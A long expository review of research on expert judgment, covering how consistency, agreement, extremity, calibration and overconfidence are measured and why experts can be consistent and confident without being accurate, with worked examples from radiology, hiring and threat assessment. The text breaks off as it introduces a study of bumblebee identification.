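# Expert Judgment: Consistency, Confidence and Accuracy

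## The claim and how its parts are measured

Expert judgment is the opinion of a trained or experienced person on a question that measurement and calculation do not settle, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, or what a company will earn next year. Courts, hospitals, banks and governments rely on it, often because data are scarce or the decision is urgent. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often by comparing experts with novices, who have little or no training in the field.

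One common summary of that research is that experts have steadier judgment than novices but are overconfident in it. This combines four claims: that experts more often give the same answer when they see the same case again, that they agree more with one another, that their answers are less extreme, and that they are more confident than their accuracy warrants. Any one of these can be true when the others are false, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of study.

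The claim matters in practice because many organisations now let an automated system propose a decision and have a person check it, who can overrule the system. Suppose the system is right in 85% of cases and the reviewer in 75%. If the reviewer overrules the system whenever they disagree, the final decisions are right in only 75% of cases, because the reviewer's answer always stands. Human review improves on the system only if the reviewer overrules it selectively, in cases where the system is wrong and the reviewer is right. Reviewers often have only their own sense of certainty to identify those cases, and it is unreliable if they are more confident than accurate.

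An organisation that keeps no record of outcomes may take consistency, agreement and moderation as proof that its reviewers are accurate, because judgments with these qualities look like good judgments. Reviewers who agree because they all learned the same rules also tend to miss the same errors, so a second reviewer adds little.

### The measures

Researchers use several of these terms loosely. "Consistency" in particular may refer to one judge or to a group. The table gives each term a single meaning.

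| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | How far one judge gives the same answer to the same case on different occasions | A radiologist reads 20 scans twice, a month apart, and gives 17 of them the same reading both times: 85% |
| Agreement | How closely different judges' answers to the same case cluster together | Three assessors put a risk at 60, 62 and 64 (standard deviation 2); three others put it at 30, 60 and 90 (standard deviation 30) |
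| Extremity | How far a judgment lies from the middle of the scale, or from the base rate (how often the event happens in cases of that kind) | On a scale from 0 to 100, a rating of 90 lies 40 points from the middle |
| Accuracy | How close judgments come to the true value or outcome | Estimates of 90 and 120 for a true value of 100 miss by 15 on average |
| Bias and noise | Bias is the average error that judges share; noise is the scatter of judgments around their own average | Appraisals of $310,000, $320,000 and $330,000 for a house worth $300,000: a bias of $20,000, and noise with a standard deviation of $10,000 |
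| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right | Of 50 answers that a judge gave with 80% confidence, 40 are right: a perfect match |
| Overconfidence | Average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive | A judge is 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time: 15 points |
| Hit rate | The share of a judge's stated ranges that contain the true value | Ten 90% ranges, of which four contain the truth: 40% |
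| Overprecision | Overconfidence shown by ranges or probability distributions that are too narrow | The same ten ranges should have caught about nine true values and caught four: a shortfall of 50 points |
| Resolution (or metacognitive sensitivity) | How well confidence separates a judge's right answers from the wrong ones | A judge is 85% sure on average when right and 60% sure when wrong: a gap of 25 points |

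A judge who answers 50 to every case is perfectly consistent but useless. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, therefore pair consistency with discrimination, the degree to which a judge gives different answers to different cases. Their index, CWS, is discrimination divided by inconsistency, calculated as the variance between a judge's answers to different cases over the variance between repeated answers to the same case. A judge who rates one case at 30 and later 34, and another at 70 and later 66, has a CWS of 162. The CWS would be only 2 if the ratings were 45 and 55 for the first case and 55 and 65 for the second. Weiss and colleagues treat a high value as necessary for skill but not sufficient, since a judge may consistently distinguish cases by the wrong feature.

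Agreement has a similar weakness, because people can agree on a poor answer. Researchers still often use it in place of accuracy when they have no better measure, since no later event shows whether a film review or a prison sentence was correct. Geurts, Granhag and colleagues had this problem in *Assessing Threats of Violence*, where people assessed the danger in fictitious cases, which have no outcomes. They treated expert quality partly as reliability, within one judge and between judges, and measured agreement by the standard deviation of each group's ratings. They also used a coarser test, which was whether members of a group disagreed about whether a detail indicated more risk or less. The coarser test may be more useful for decisions, since two assessors who differ over "strong" and "very strong" will probably act alike.

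How extreme a forecast is depends on the point it is measured from. If 10% of parolees reoffend, a forecast of 50% is at the midpoint of the scale but 40 points from the base rate, while a forecast of 12% is close to the base rate but far from the midpoint. Extremity is not a fault in itself, because in a clear case the accurate answer lies near one end of the scale.

Measuring accuracy requires choosing how heavily to count large errors. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) put factual questions to groups of life scientists. They rescaled the answers and took logarithms so that every question would count about equally and no single wild guess would dominate a person's score. Squaring the errors instead would give wild guesses the most weight and could rank the same people differently.

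Calibration and resolution are easy to confuse, but a judge can have one without the other. A judge who reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because the confidence ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second judge is right 60% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This judge is overconfident by 29 points, but anyone who learned the pattern could identify all the errors. For someone deciding when to overrule a machine, the second judge's overconfidence is easier to correct than the first judge's lack of resolution.

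Resolution has more than one formula, and two appear in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*. Yates's separation is the gap between confidence when right and confidence when wrong. Murphy's resolution reflects how far the share of right answers at each confidence level departs from the overall share. Average overconfidence can hide poor calibration. For example, a judge who claims 100% confidence half the time and 60% the other half, and is right 80% of the time at each level, has an average overconfidence of zero but is poorly calibrated at both.

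### Two readings of "experts are overconfident"

The claim that experts are overconfident can mean that their confidence exceeds their accuracy, or that this excess is larger in experts than in novices. Writers often switch between these meanings, although the two require different evidence. A study of experts alone can settle the first, but the second requires a study that also asks novices comparable questions.

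Suppose experts are 80% sure and 70% right, while novices are 65% sure and 50% right. The experts are overconfident by 10 points and the novices by 15. Although the experts are overconfident and more confident than the novices, expertise has not inflated their confidence, because training has raised confidence by 15 points and accuracy by 20. Only a wider gap between confidence and accuracy among experts than among novices would support the idea that expertise makes people surer than their accuracy justifies.

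Even that wider gap would not show that training makes people overconfident. People who were already overconfident may be more likely to enter a profession or rise in it, and a comparison at a single point in time cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of training.

A 90% range can miss the truth because its centre is off or because it is too narrow. Expertise may well move the centre closer to the truth while also narrowing the range, and the hit rate reflects only the net effect.

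### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three forms of overconfidence in the literature. Overestimation is believing that one performed better than one did, as when a student thinks five answers on a ten-question quiz were right but only three were. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, as when a student expects the top score in a class where half the students did better. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one knows the truth. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

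Overestimation and overprecision are the main concerns here because they affect whether we should trust a reviewer's certainty about a case. Overplacement matters mostly when people decide whose opinion should prevail.

The most common method mixes the two forms of most interest, overestimating one's performance and being too certain of one's beliefs. Researchers ask a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how sure the person is, from 50% to 100%. Someone who is too sure of the answer has done both on that item. To separate them, Moore and Healy ask about a whole set of items, for instance how many of the ten the person got right. A person might report 80% confidence on each item, which implies eight right answers, and still estimate a total of six.

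The forms can also run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain this with a model in which people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. A sensible person then blends a prior expectation with a gut feeling about how the quiz went:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × gut feeling

The less reliable the gut feeling, the larger the weight w on the prior expectation. Suppose everyone expects a score of 5 out of 10 beforehand, gut feelings are right on average, and w is one half for one's own score and three quarters for other people's. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, each person guesses 7 for themselves and 6 for the others, so they underestimate their own score but believe they beat the others. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, each person guesses 3 for themselves and 4 for the others, so they overestimate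 their own score but believe they did worse than average.

This complicates comparisons between experts and novices, because the same quiz can be easy for the expert and hard for the novice. Under the model, the novice will then overestimate their score and the expert will underestimate theirs, even if both are equally good at sensing how they did. A larger gap between estimated and actual scores among novices might therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions much more than a lack of self-knowledge.

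Confusing the forms also leads to bad inferences outside the laboratory. Collins notes in *The three faces of overconfidence* that if 90% of people think they drive better than average, that is no evidence that a chief executive was overconfident in buying a competitor. Researchers still disagree about how separate the forms are. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) argue that the three forms share a common core and that people reliably differ in it. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, question whether overconfidence is stable enough within a person to treat as a trait. Even if the forms share a common core, researchers cannot measure one and report the result as a finding about another.

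### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" here means a person with training or long experience in the field being judged. This definition is deliberately broad because studies define experts differently. *Are experts overconfident?* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2023) distinguishes experts by experience (time on the task), knowledge (high scores on a test) and title (a job or a degree). Other researchers ask colleagues to name the experts. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set a stricter standard, requiring knowledge from experience or training that leads to superior performance the person can reproduce. Their counterexample is an astrologer who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars but predicts nothing.

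Years of work are the easiest criterion of expertise to apply, but a weak one. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, objects to the popular rule that ten years make an expert. The figure is an average, and some people become experts sooner. Others reach the level of a competent journeyman and stay there. Time in a job also differs from time spent on the task in question. A study that recruits by seniority may therefore find little difference between its experts and novices because the expert group mixes excellent and ordinary practitioners.

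Peer nomination uses what colleagues know about one another's skill, which certificates do not record. Hoffman describes electric utilities whose managers identified the people everyone consulted about a particular kind of fault. But if people who sound sure are more likely to be nominated, a study of nominated experts may find high confidence partly because of how it recruited them. Burgman and colleagues measured reputation directly by having participants rate one another from 0 to 10, sometimes after introductions of about a minute. They also recorded each scientist's years of experience, publications and highest relevant qualification, and compared the peer ratings with accuracy on the test questions.

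The same worry is stronger when people describe themselves as experts. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) studies claims to knowledge that nobody could have, and separates people who regard themselves as experts from people who really know the subject.

Measured performance comes closest to what most people mean by expertise, but it too can mislead, because scores depend partly on luck, especially on short tests. Suppose someone who would be right 70% of the time in the long run gets nine out of ten questions right, with an average confidence of 75%. On that test the person looks underconfident by 15 points but is actually overconfident by 5. Choosing the top scorers as "experts" and judging their confidence on the same test will produce many such cases. Judging their confidence on a fresh set of questions avoids this problem.

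Brauer (2004) distinguishes experts who combine many features into one overall verdict from those who explain the features and options to other people. A critic and a sales adviser may know the same products equally well but differ greatly in how much practice they have giving strong opinions, which matters for any test of how extreme experts' judgments are. Researchers also need to choose novices carefully. Geurts and colleagues recruited members of the public as well as students, reasoning that students are already on their way to becoming professionals.

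Hoffman advises combining criteria from at least two, and ideally three, of five classes: detailed career histories, professional standards or licences, measured performance on familiar tasks, evidence of whom colleagues consult, and close study of what a person knows and how they reason. This takes far more work than counting years of experience.

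## Why consistency can rise without accuracy

Training can make judgments more consistent without making them more accurate, because judges can go wrong in two separate ways. They may all err in the same direction, and their judgments may vary. Learning a common method usually reduces the variation, but it reduces the shared error only if the method is right.

### Shared error and scatter

Suppose many judges estimate the value of the same house. Each judge's error is the group's average error, b, plus that judge's own deviation from the average, d. Squaring the error gives

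(b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d²

The deviations cancel out across the group by definition, so the middle term averages zero. That leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is b and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied bias for most of his career before turning to noise, stressed in an interview with Thought Economics that the two contribute to error on the same basis. Ten points of scatter do as much damage as ten points of bias.

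The table applies the equation to two invented groups.

| Group | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error, one judge | Mean squared error, average of 25 judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 12 | 5 | 144 + 25 = 169 | 144 + 1 = 145 |
| Novices | 4 | 12 | 16 + 144 = 160 | 16 + 5.8 = about 22 |

The experts agree much more closely than the novices, yet a single expert is slightly less accurate than a single novice. Only a large bias produces this result. Cutting the noise from 12 to 5 lowers the mean squared error by 119, so the experts would have been more accurate than the novices with any bias below about 11.6, nearly three times the novices' bias. Training that makes people more consistent will therefore often make them more accurate, even if it teaches them all the same modest error.

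Pooling changes the comparison much more. Averaging 25 independent judges divides the squared noise by 25 but does not change the bias. A panel of 25 experts still has a typical error of about 12 points, hardly better than one expert, while the typical error of a panel of 25 novices falls to less than 5. This calculation assumes that the novices err independently. If talking first had given their errors a correlation of 0.3, the panel's mean squared error would be about 63 instead of 22.

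Noise has two sources: judges differ from one another, and each judge wavers. Of the novices' squared noise of 144, perhaps 80 comes from some people being consistently stricter than others and 64 from wavering. If every novice became perfectly self-consistent, the 80 would remain. An organisation can employ people who never contradict themselves and still give the same client very different answers depending on who handles the file. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak about insurance underwriters who varied widely when assessing the same thing, and how little anyone had known about it.

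In remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman also held that reducing either bias or noise improves accuracy, and that each requires different procedures. The first point holds only if the other kind of error stays the same. A checklist that removes noise may add bias if one of its items is wrong.

### How much steadier use of the evidence can achieve

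The error equation starts from the judgments and does not explain how people reach them. For that, psychologists have long used the lens model of Egon Brunswik. A judge can't see the outcome directly, only cues to it. An interviewer who wants to know how well a candidate will do the job sees test scores, references and behaviour in a meeting. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the judge's answers, and then compare the two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting equation as

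rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the task, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
- Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's own answers. Researchers read it as the steadiness with which the judge applies a rule.
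- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is 1 when the judge's weights work as well as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge makes good use of information that the weighted sums miss.

Achievement is a correlation, so a constant bias doesn't affect it. A judge who adds 20 points to every answer has the same rₐ as before.

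If C is zero, a judge with G = 0.7 in a task with Rₑ = 0.8 has an achievement of 0.34 when Rₛ is 0.6, 0.45 when Rₛ is 0.8, and 0.56 when Rₛ is 1. This maximum equals G × Rₑ, and only better weights or better cues can raise it. A less consistent judge with better weights (G = 0.95, Rₛ = 0.8) reaches 0.61, which is higher than the perfectly consistent judge's 0.56. If G is zero, greater consistency has no effect on achievement, and if G is negative, it lowers achievement.

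Predictability depends on which question the judge has to answer. Larrick and Feiler point out that financial analysts can value a company's stock quite well, because earnings and market ratios are good cues to value. Changes in the price are close to a random walk, so Rₑ is near zero for an analyst trying to predict them, and being more consistent won't make the predictions more accurate.

The ceiling G × Rₑ is also the accuracy of a formula that replaces the judges and applies their own weights with perfect consistency, a procedure called bootstrapping. Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, the average ceiling was 0.64 and the average achievement was 0.55.

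Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, went further by keeping the consistency and discarding the judges' weights. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, rating each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a sum of the seven ratings under random weights between 0 and 0.5. One version used the same weights for every candidate, and the other drew new weights for each. They ran each version 10,000 times and correlated the resulting scores with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

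| How the seven ratings became one | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologist's overall judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (mean) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, the same for all (mean) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

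At Company B, all 10,000 sets of fixed random weights beat the psychologists in both samples, and at Company A about 77% of them did. This is strong evidence that using information inconsistently reduces accuracy, but it does not show that consistency is enough. Every random weight was positive, so each formula already reflected the most important fact, that better ratings go with better performance. With the signs reversed, the formulas would have been just as consistent but would have picked out the worst candidates. Even the best-fitting weights had limited accuracy, and their figures are somewhat inflated because Yu and Kuncel fitted the weights to the same candidates on whom they tested them. Each sample involved between 23 and 30 assessors, with too few cases per person to score them separately, so the psychologists' figures combine each person's inconsistency with differences between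 people.

Because of the second term in the equation, greater consistency can even lower accuracy. If G is 0.9, Rₑ 0.6, Rₛ 0.8 and C 0.3, achievement is 0.43 from the cues plus 0.14 from the judge's extra knowledge, or about 0.58. If the judge then follows the weighted sum exactly, Rₛ rises to 1, the second term disappears, and achievement drops to 0.54. This could happen to an assessor who used to notice rare warning signs but now only adds up the scores. Yu and Kuncel doubt that it happens often, because such signs are rare and people tend to see them where there are none.

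The same example shows that Rₛ can understate a judge's consistency, which can be measured directly only by repeating cases. A judge who follows a complicated rule perfectly will give the same answer every time a case is repeated, but will still have an Rₛ below 1 if a weighted sum cannot reproduce the rule.

### Consistency on cases that mislead

With repeated cases and two possible answers, the link between consistency and accuracy is easy to work out. If a judge picks the right answer with probability p, and the second reading is independent of the first, both readings are right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². The chance that they match is

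p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. For p = 0.2 it is 0.04 + 0.64, which is also 68%. A judge who is right about a case 20% of the time is therefore exactly as consistent as one who is right 80% of the time. Consistency is lowest, at 50%, when the judge is equally likely to be right or wrong.

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) builds on this symmetry. In its model, an expert samples an odd number of cues from a case and chooses the answer that most of them favour. If the expert samples five cues and each has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each cue has only a 30% chance, the majority is right 16% of the time. Two readings of the same case match about 73% of the time with either probability. Litvinova and colleagues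 call the first sort of case "kind" and the second "wicked".

Confidence in the model depends on how one-sided the sampled cues are. If s is the share of cues that favour the chosen answer,

confidence = 1 − √(s(1 − s))

Confidence is 1 when all five cues point to the same answer, 0.6 when four do, and 0.51 when three do. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so an expert is as confident when all five cues point to the wrong answer as when they all point to the right one. If all experts draw on the same pool of cues, they will also agree most on the cases where each of them is most consistent and most confident, whether or not they are right.

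To test this, Litvinova and colleagues reanalysed two sets of medical readings. In the first, 102 radiologists read a set of mammograms and then read a second set three to nine months later. They did not know that the second set included some of the same images. The study produced 5,352 repeated readings of 58 mammograms. In the second, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart. The typical radiologist changed the diagnosis on 21% of the repeated mammograms, and the typical reader of spine images changed it on 13% of the X-rays.

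The more the experts disagreed about an image at first, the less confident each of them was and the more likely each was to change the diagnosis months later. In the mammogram data, this held clearly even for images that most radiologists had misread. The spine data suggested the same, but included too few wicked cases to confirm it. Inconsistency also varied much more between images than between experts, which suggests that an expert's consistency score depends heavily on which cases they read. Contrary to a further prediction, keeping the more confident of two conflicting readings did not lower accuracy on wicked cases.

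A rough calculation from the published medians supports this account. The radiologists were right about 72% of the time on the first reading. If every radiologist had had the same 72% chance of reading each image correctly, two readings would have differed 40% of the time, almost twice as often as they did. The chance of a correct reading must therefore have varied a great deal. Either radiologists consistently misread some images and consistently got others right, or individual radiologists had stable thresholds that made some of them consistently wrong on borderline images.

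All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the wicked cases in that data are healthy women whom most radiologists would call back for more tests. The data contain no evidence about tumours that radiologists consistently miss. Litvinova and colleagues also caution that some ways of deciding, such as comparing a case with remembered examples, might not produce the same pattern.

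How much a consistent answer should reassure anyone depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 80% of cases are kind, where each reading has an 80% chance of being right, and 20% are wicked, where the chance is 20%. A single reading is then right 68% of the time, and two matching readings are right 76% of the time. With equal numbers of kind and wicked cases, both figures are 50%, so a second matching reading is no evidence that the answer is right.

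### Agreement and discrimination as tests of expertise

Researchers who cannot check answers against outcomes have looked for qualities that any real expert must have. In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that one of these is agreement with other experts. The reasoning is that if two specialists reach different conclusions about the same slide, at least one of them is wrong, so people who often disagree cannot all be experts. In *Why Do Experts Disagree?*, Shanteau (2000) recounts this argument, which cast doubt on the expertise of pathologists whose ratings correlated only 0.55, and replies that disagreement is natural among experts.

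Both positions are partly right. If two judges' answers each have a correlation of r with the truth, their correlation with each other must be at least 2r² − 1. For r = 0.9 the minimum is 0.62, so two very accurate judges must agree fairly well. For r = 0.7 it is slightly below zero, so two judges that accurate could show no agreement at all. Einhorn's condition therefore applies in fields where experts can be very accurate. In fields such as hiring, where even the best-fitting formula in Yu and Kuncel's data reached a correlation of only 0.40, disagreement between experts proves little about their skill.

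David Weiss and James Shanteau designed the CWS (Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau) index to need only one judge's answers. The index is the judge's discrimination divided by their inconsistency. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau showed in two studies that it could distinguish experts from nonexperts, and they offered it as a partial definition of expertise.

An assessor who has learned a rule backwards can still apply it consistently. For example, if four prisoners have true chances of reoffending of 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the assessor might rate them 80, 60, 30 and 10, and give the same ratings a month later. Because the ratings don't change, the denominator of the CWS is zero and the index is infinitely high. A second assessor who rates each prisoner once five points too low and once five points too high gets a CWS of only about 39. If the first assessor's colleagues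 learned the same backwards rule, they agree perfectly and also satisfy Einhorn's condition. The first assessor's average error is zero too, because the ratings that are 70 and 30 points too high cancel out those that are 30 and 70 points too low. The fault appears only when someone compares each rating with whether the prisoner reoffended.

Few real assessors have their rule exactly backwards, and where people have some skill, these measures tend to go along with accuracy. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) compared "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. Participants read statements such as that China was "likely" to seize a certain shoal, and translated the phrase into a number. They counted as consistent if they gave "likely" about the same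 number whatever the event, and as discriminating if they gave "almost certain" and "almost impossible" numbers that were far apart. The superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on these tests.

Mellers and colleagues selected people for their accuracy and found that they were consistent, which is what we would expect if consistency is necessary for good judgment. To show that consistent people are accurate, a study would have to select people for their consistency and then measure their accuracy. One of the consistency measures Mellers and colleagues used also rewarded people for giving a narrow range of plausible numbers, which can equally be a sign of overprecision.

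### Why confidence follows coherence

The assessor with the backwards rule would probably feel sure of it. In 1973, Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "illusion of validity" for the unwarranted confidence that comes from a good fit between the evidence and the prediction. People who read a description that matches their stereotype of a librarian are confident that the person is a librarian, even if the description is scanty, unreliable or out of date. They judge how well the description fits the stereotype and give little weight to how well such descriptions predict a person's occupation.

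Overlapping evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose two cues each have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance. If they are independent, the best combination has a correlation of 0.57. If they correlate 0.9 with each other, as two interviewers' ratings might if both were reacting to the same remark, the best combination reaches only 0.41. But the overlapping cues will agree about nearly every candidate, while the independent cues will often conflict, so someone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be more confident in the less useful pair.

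Kahneman encountered the illusion as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, evaluating candidates for officer training. The evaluators watched each group tackle an obstacle course without a leader and formed clear views of who would do well. Reports from the training school later showed that their forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses. When the next group arrived, the evaluators formed impressions as clear as before and were almost as confident in them. The feedback had come months after the evaluations and concerned their forecasts in general, while their certainty came from watching a particular person.

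Experts may be especially prone to this because they can find more structure in a case. In *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, Camerer and Johnson (1991) asked how experts can know so much and predict so badly. They defined an expert as someone with experience of making predictions in a field and some professional or social credentials, whether or not the predictions were accurate. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, Camerer and Johnson attributed much of this poor prediction to configural rules, in which the meaning of one cue depends on another. For example, an admissions tutor might consider only applicants with both good grades and good test scores.

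Configural rules appeal to experts because they are easier than weighing and adding cues, and because they make good stories. In one of Camerer and Johnson's examples, a woman hallucinates a raven beside her husband's head and says it reminds her of Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concludes that she imagines dying or leaving him, like Lenore in the poem. This interpretation explains every detail, while a weighted sum of "raven" and "has read Poe" could hardly do so. There are also many possible configural rules, since six cues form 15 pairs, and an expert can usually find one that explains a case after the fact. The rules predict badly when people take one that explained a single case and apply it to others where it doesn't hold.

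Einhorn found a clear instance of the paradox in 1972. Pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival. The pathologists had recorded useful information but lost it when they combined the features into an overall rating.

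Camerer and Johnson's account makes experts sound worse at using information than the wider evidence supports. They reported that experts seem to use fewer cues than novices, but Larrick and Feiler find no consensus on this and note that experts usually reveal more and better cues than novices when thinking aloud. Selective attention can also help. Larrick and Feiler describe a dermatology experiment in which trainee doctors diagnosed skin conditions more accurately when they first read a list of everything visible in the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, presumably because it disrupted a routine that already led them to the right features. Whether an expert's more coherent picture is also more accurate depends on whether experience has corrected the routine behind it.

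### Why knowing base rates can moderate experts

The knowledge that makes a story more convincing may also include how often such stories come true. A forecaster who knows that a cue is weak should keep predictions close to the average. In the first company Yu and Kuncel studied, psychologists' ratings correlated 0.17 with later performance. The best prediction for a candidate rated two standard deviations above average is therefore performance only about a third of a standard deviation above average (0.17 × 2 = 0.34). An assessor who expects a candidate to perform as far above average as they interviewed is treating the correlation as if it were 1.

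Mellers and colleagues gave their participants a medical problem that shows the effect for probabilities. About 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive in 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer will test positive, and so will about 950 of the 9,900 without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 80 out of roughly 1,030, or about 8%. A novice who considers only the test's 80% detection rate may well answer 80%.

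The right answer is much less extreme than the novice's when measured from the base rate (7 points away instead of 79), but more extreme when measured from the midpoint of the scale (42 points away instead of 30). A study that measures extremity from the midpoint would therefore count the better answer as the more extreme one whenever the event is rare.

Training does not guarantee that people use base rates. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors, nurses and even statisticians neglected them. Experience can also supply the wrong base rate. A specialist at a referral clinic where 20% of patients have cancer would correctly read a positive result as a 68% chance of disease. If that specialist moves to a screening programme and still assumes the 20% rate, the estimate for every woman who tests positive will be 60 points too high, and colleagues from the same clinic will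 agree with it.

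## Experiments on agreement and extremity

Giving experts and novices the same cases is the most direct way to find out whether experts agree with one another more than novices do, or judge less extremely. Geurts and colleagues did this with threats of violence, a subject on which prosecutors, judges and company heads consult specialists. They recruited 44 threat assessment professionals, who averaged about 13 years in the field, mostly through European and Canadian professional associations. They also recruited 44 students through a Swedish university and 45 members of the public through an online job site.

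### Agreement on details and on whole cases

Participants read three fictitious cases. Terry had threatened his ex-girlfriend after she left him, Marc was furious with a health minister over the drug industry, and Frank had just learned that he might lose his job at a law firm. For each case, participants first estimated the overall risk of physical violence as a percentage. They then rated individual details on a nine-point scale from a very strong decrease in risk to a very strong increase. Most of the 57 details across the three cases matched risk or protective factors from earlier research, and six were neutral, such as Terry's tattoos.

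The groups' average ratings of the details were very similar. Professionals and non-professionals differed on the direction of only two: that Rebecca had avoided all contact with Terry, and that she had moved and changed her phone number. Professionals thought these details lowered the risk, while non-professionals saw them as neutral or as raising it. Geurts and colleagues suggest that gut reactions to danger, which experts and novices share, may dominate judgments of this kind. They also concede a simpler explanation, that many of the details may have been too obvious to separate the groups. Marc's frustration, for example, is recognizable as a bad sign without any training.

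Professionals agreed more closely about the details than students or the public did. The standard deviation of a group's ratings of the same detail averaged 1.14 points among professionals, 1.48 among students and 1.75 among the public. Geurts and colleagues also counted the details on which a group's members seemed to disagree about whether the risk went up or down. They counted a detail if the confidence interval around the group's average rating included the neutral midpoint. Leaving out the neutral details, they found 3 such details out of 51 among professionals, 8 among students and 14 among the public. Groups with less spread have narrower confidence intervals, so this count partly repeats the first result.

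Carelessness may explain some of the extra spread in the public's answers, since these participants earned 30 cents for about half an hour's work. The professionals were answering questions about their own field and had more reason to concentrate.

The professionals' closer agreement disappeared when participants judged a whole case. The table gives each group's average rating of the overall risk, in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

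| Case | Professionals | Students | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc | 43 (20) | 46 (21) | 44 (25) |
| Terry | 58 (24) | 76 (17) | 72 (18) |
| Frank | 49 (24) | 48 (22) | 55 (21) |

Across the three cases, the standard deviation of the ratings averaged 23 points for professionals, 20 for students and 21 for the public. The professionals' spread was widest, relative to the other groups, in Terry's case. The scale may explain part of that gap, because ratings that average 76 can't go far above the average on a scale that ends at 100. But in Frank's case all three groups' averages were near the middle of the scale, and the professionals still agreed with each other no more than the other groups did.

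The professionals therefore agreed on what each detail meant but not on what the details meant together. This may be because many assessors use structured professional judgment, in which a guideline lists the factors to look for and explains how to score them, but the assessor is free to decide what the scores mean together. Geurts and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In its plain-language account of the study, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that professionals agree more with one another and treats agreement as a measure of quality. The data do not support the claim of greater agreement for the overall risk, which is what a client usually needs to know. A professional one standard deviation above the group's average would have put the risk from Terry at 82%, and one the same distance below it would have put it at 34%.

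The cases were fictitious, so nobody can say which group was more accurate. The professionals' ratings of the details were consistent with the research on risk factors, but everyone else's ratings broadly were too.

Professionals had a clearer advantage when participants listed up to five further things they would want to know about each case. Geurts and colleagues compared these requests with a published list of 11 key questions for threat assessors, covering matters such as the person's motives, communications and ability to plan an attack. Professionals made about 2.7 key requests per case, students about 1.2 and the public about 1.5. All three groups made about one other request per case. Motivation could explain why professionals asked for more in total, but key questions also made up a larger share of their requests, roughly 70% against 55% for students and 58% for the public. The comparison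 favours the professionals somewhat, since the list comes from their own field's literature and some of them had probably studied it. According to CREST's account, laypeople with a checklist would probably improve, but weighing how the factors interact still takes expertise. The spread in the overall ratings suggests that professionals have no common way of weighing them.

### Consistency in identifying bumblebees

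Geurts and colleagues asked for each judgment only once, so their study provides no evidence about consistency. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) repeated every question and used questions with known answers. They showed participants 20 pairs of bumblebee illustrations from two field guides. Half the pairs showed the same species and half showed different species. Participants answered "same", "different" or "don't know", with no time limit, and saw the whole set three times.

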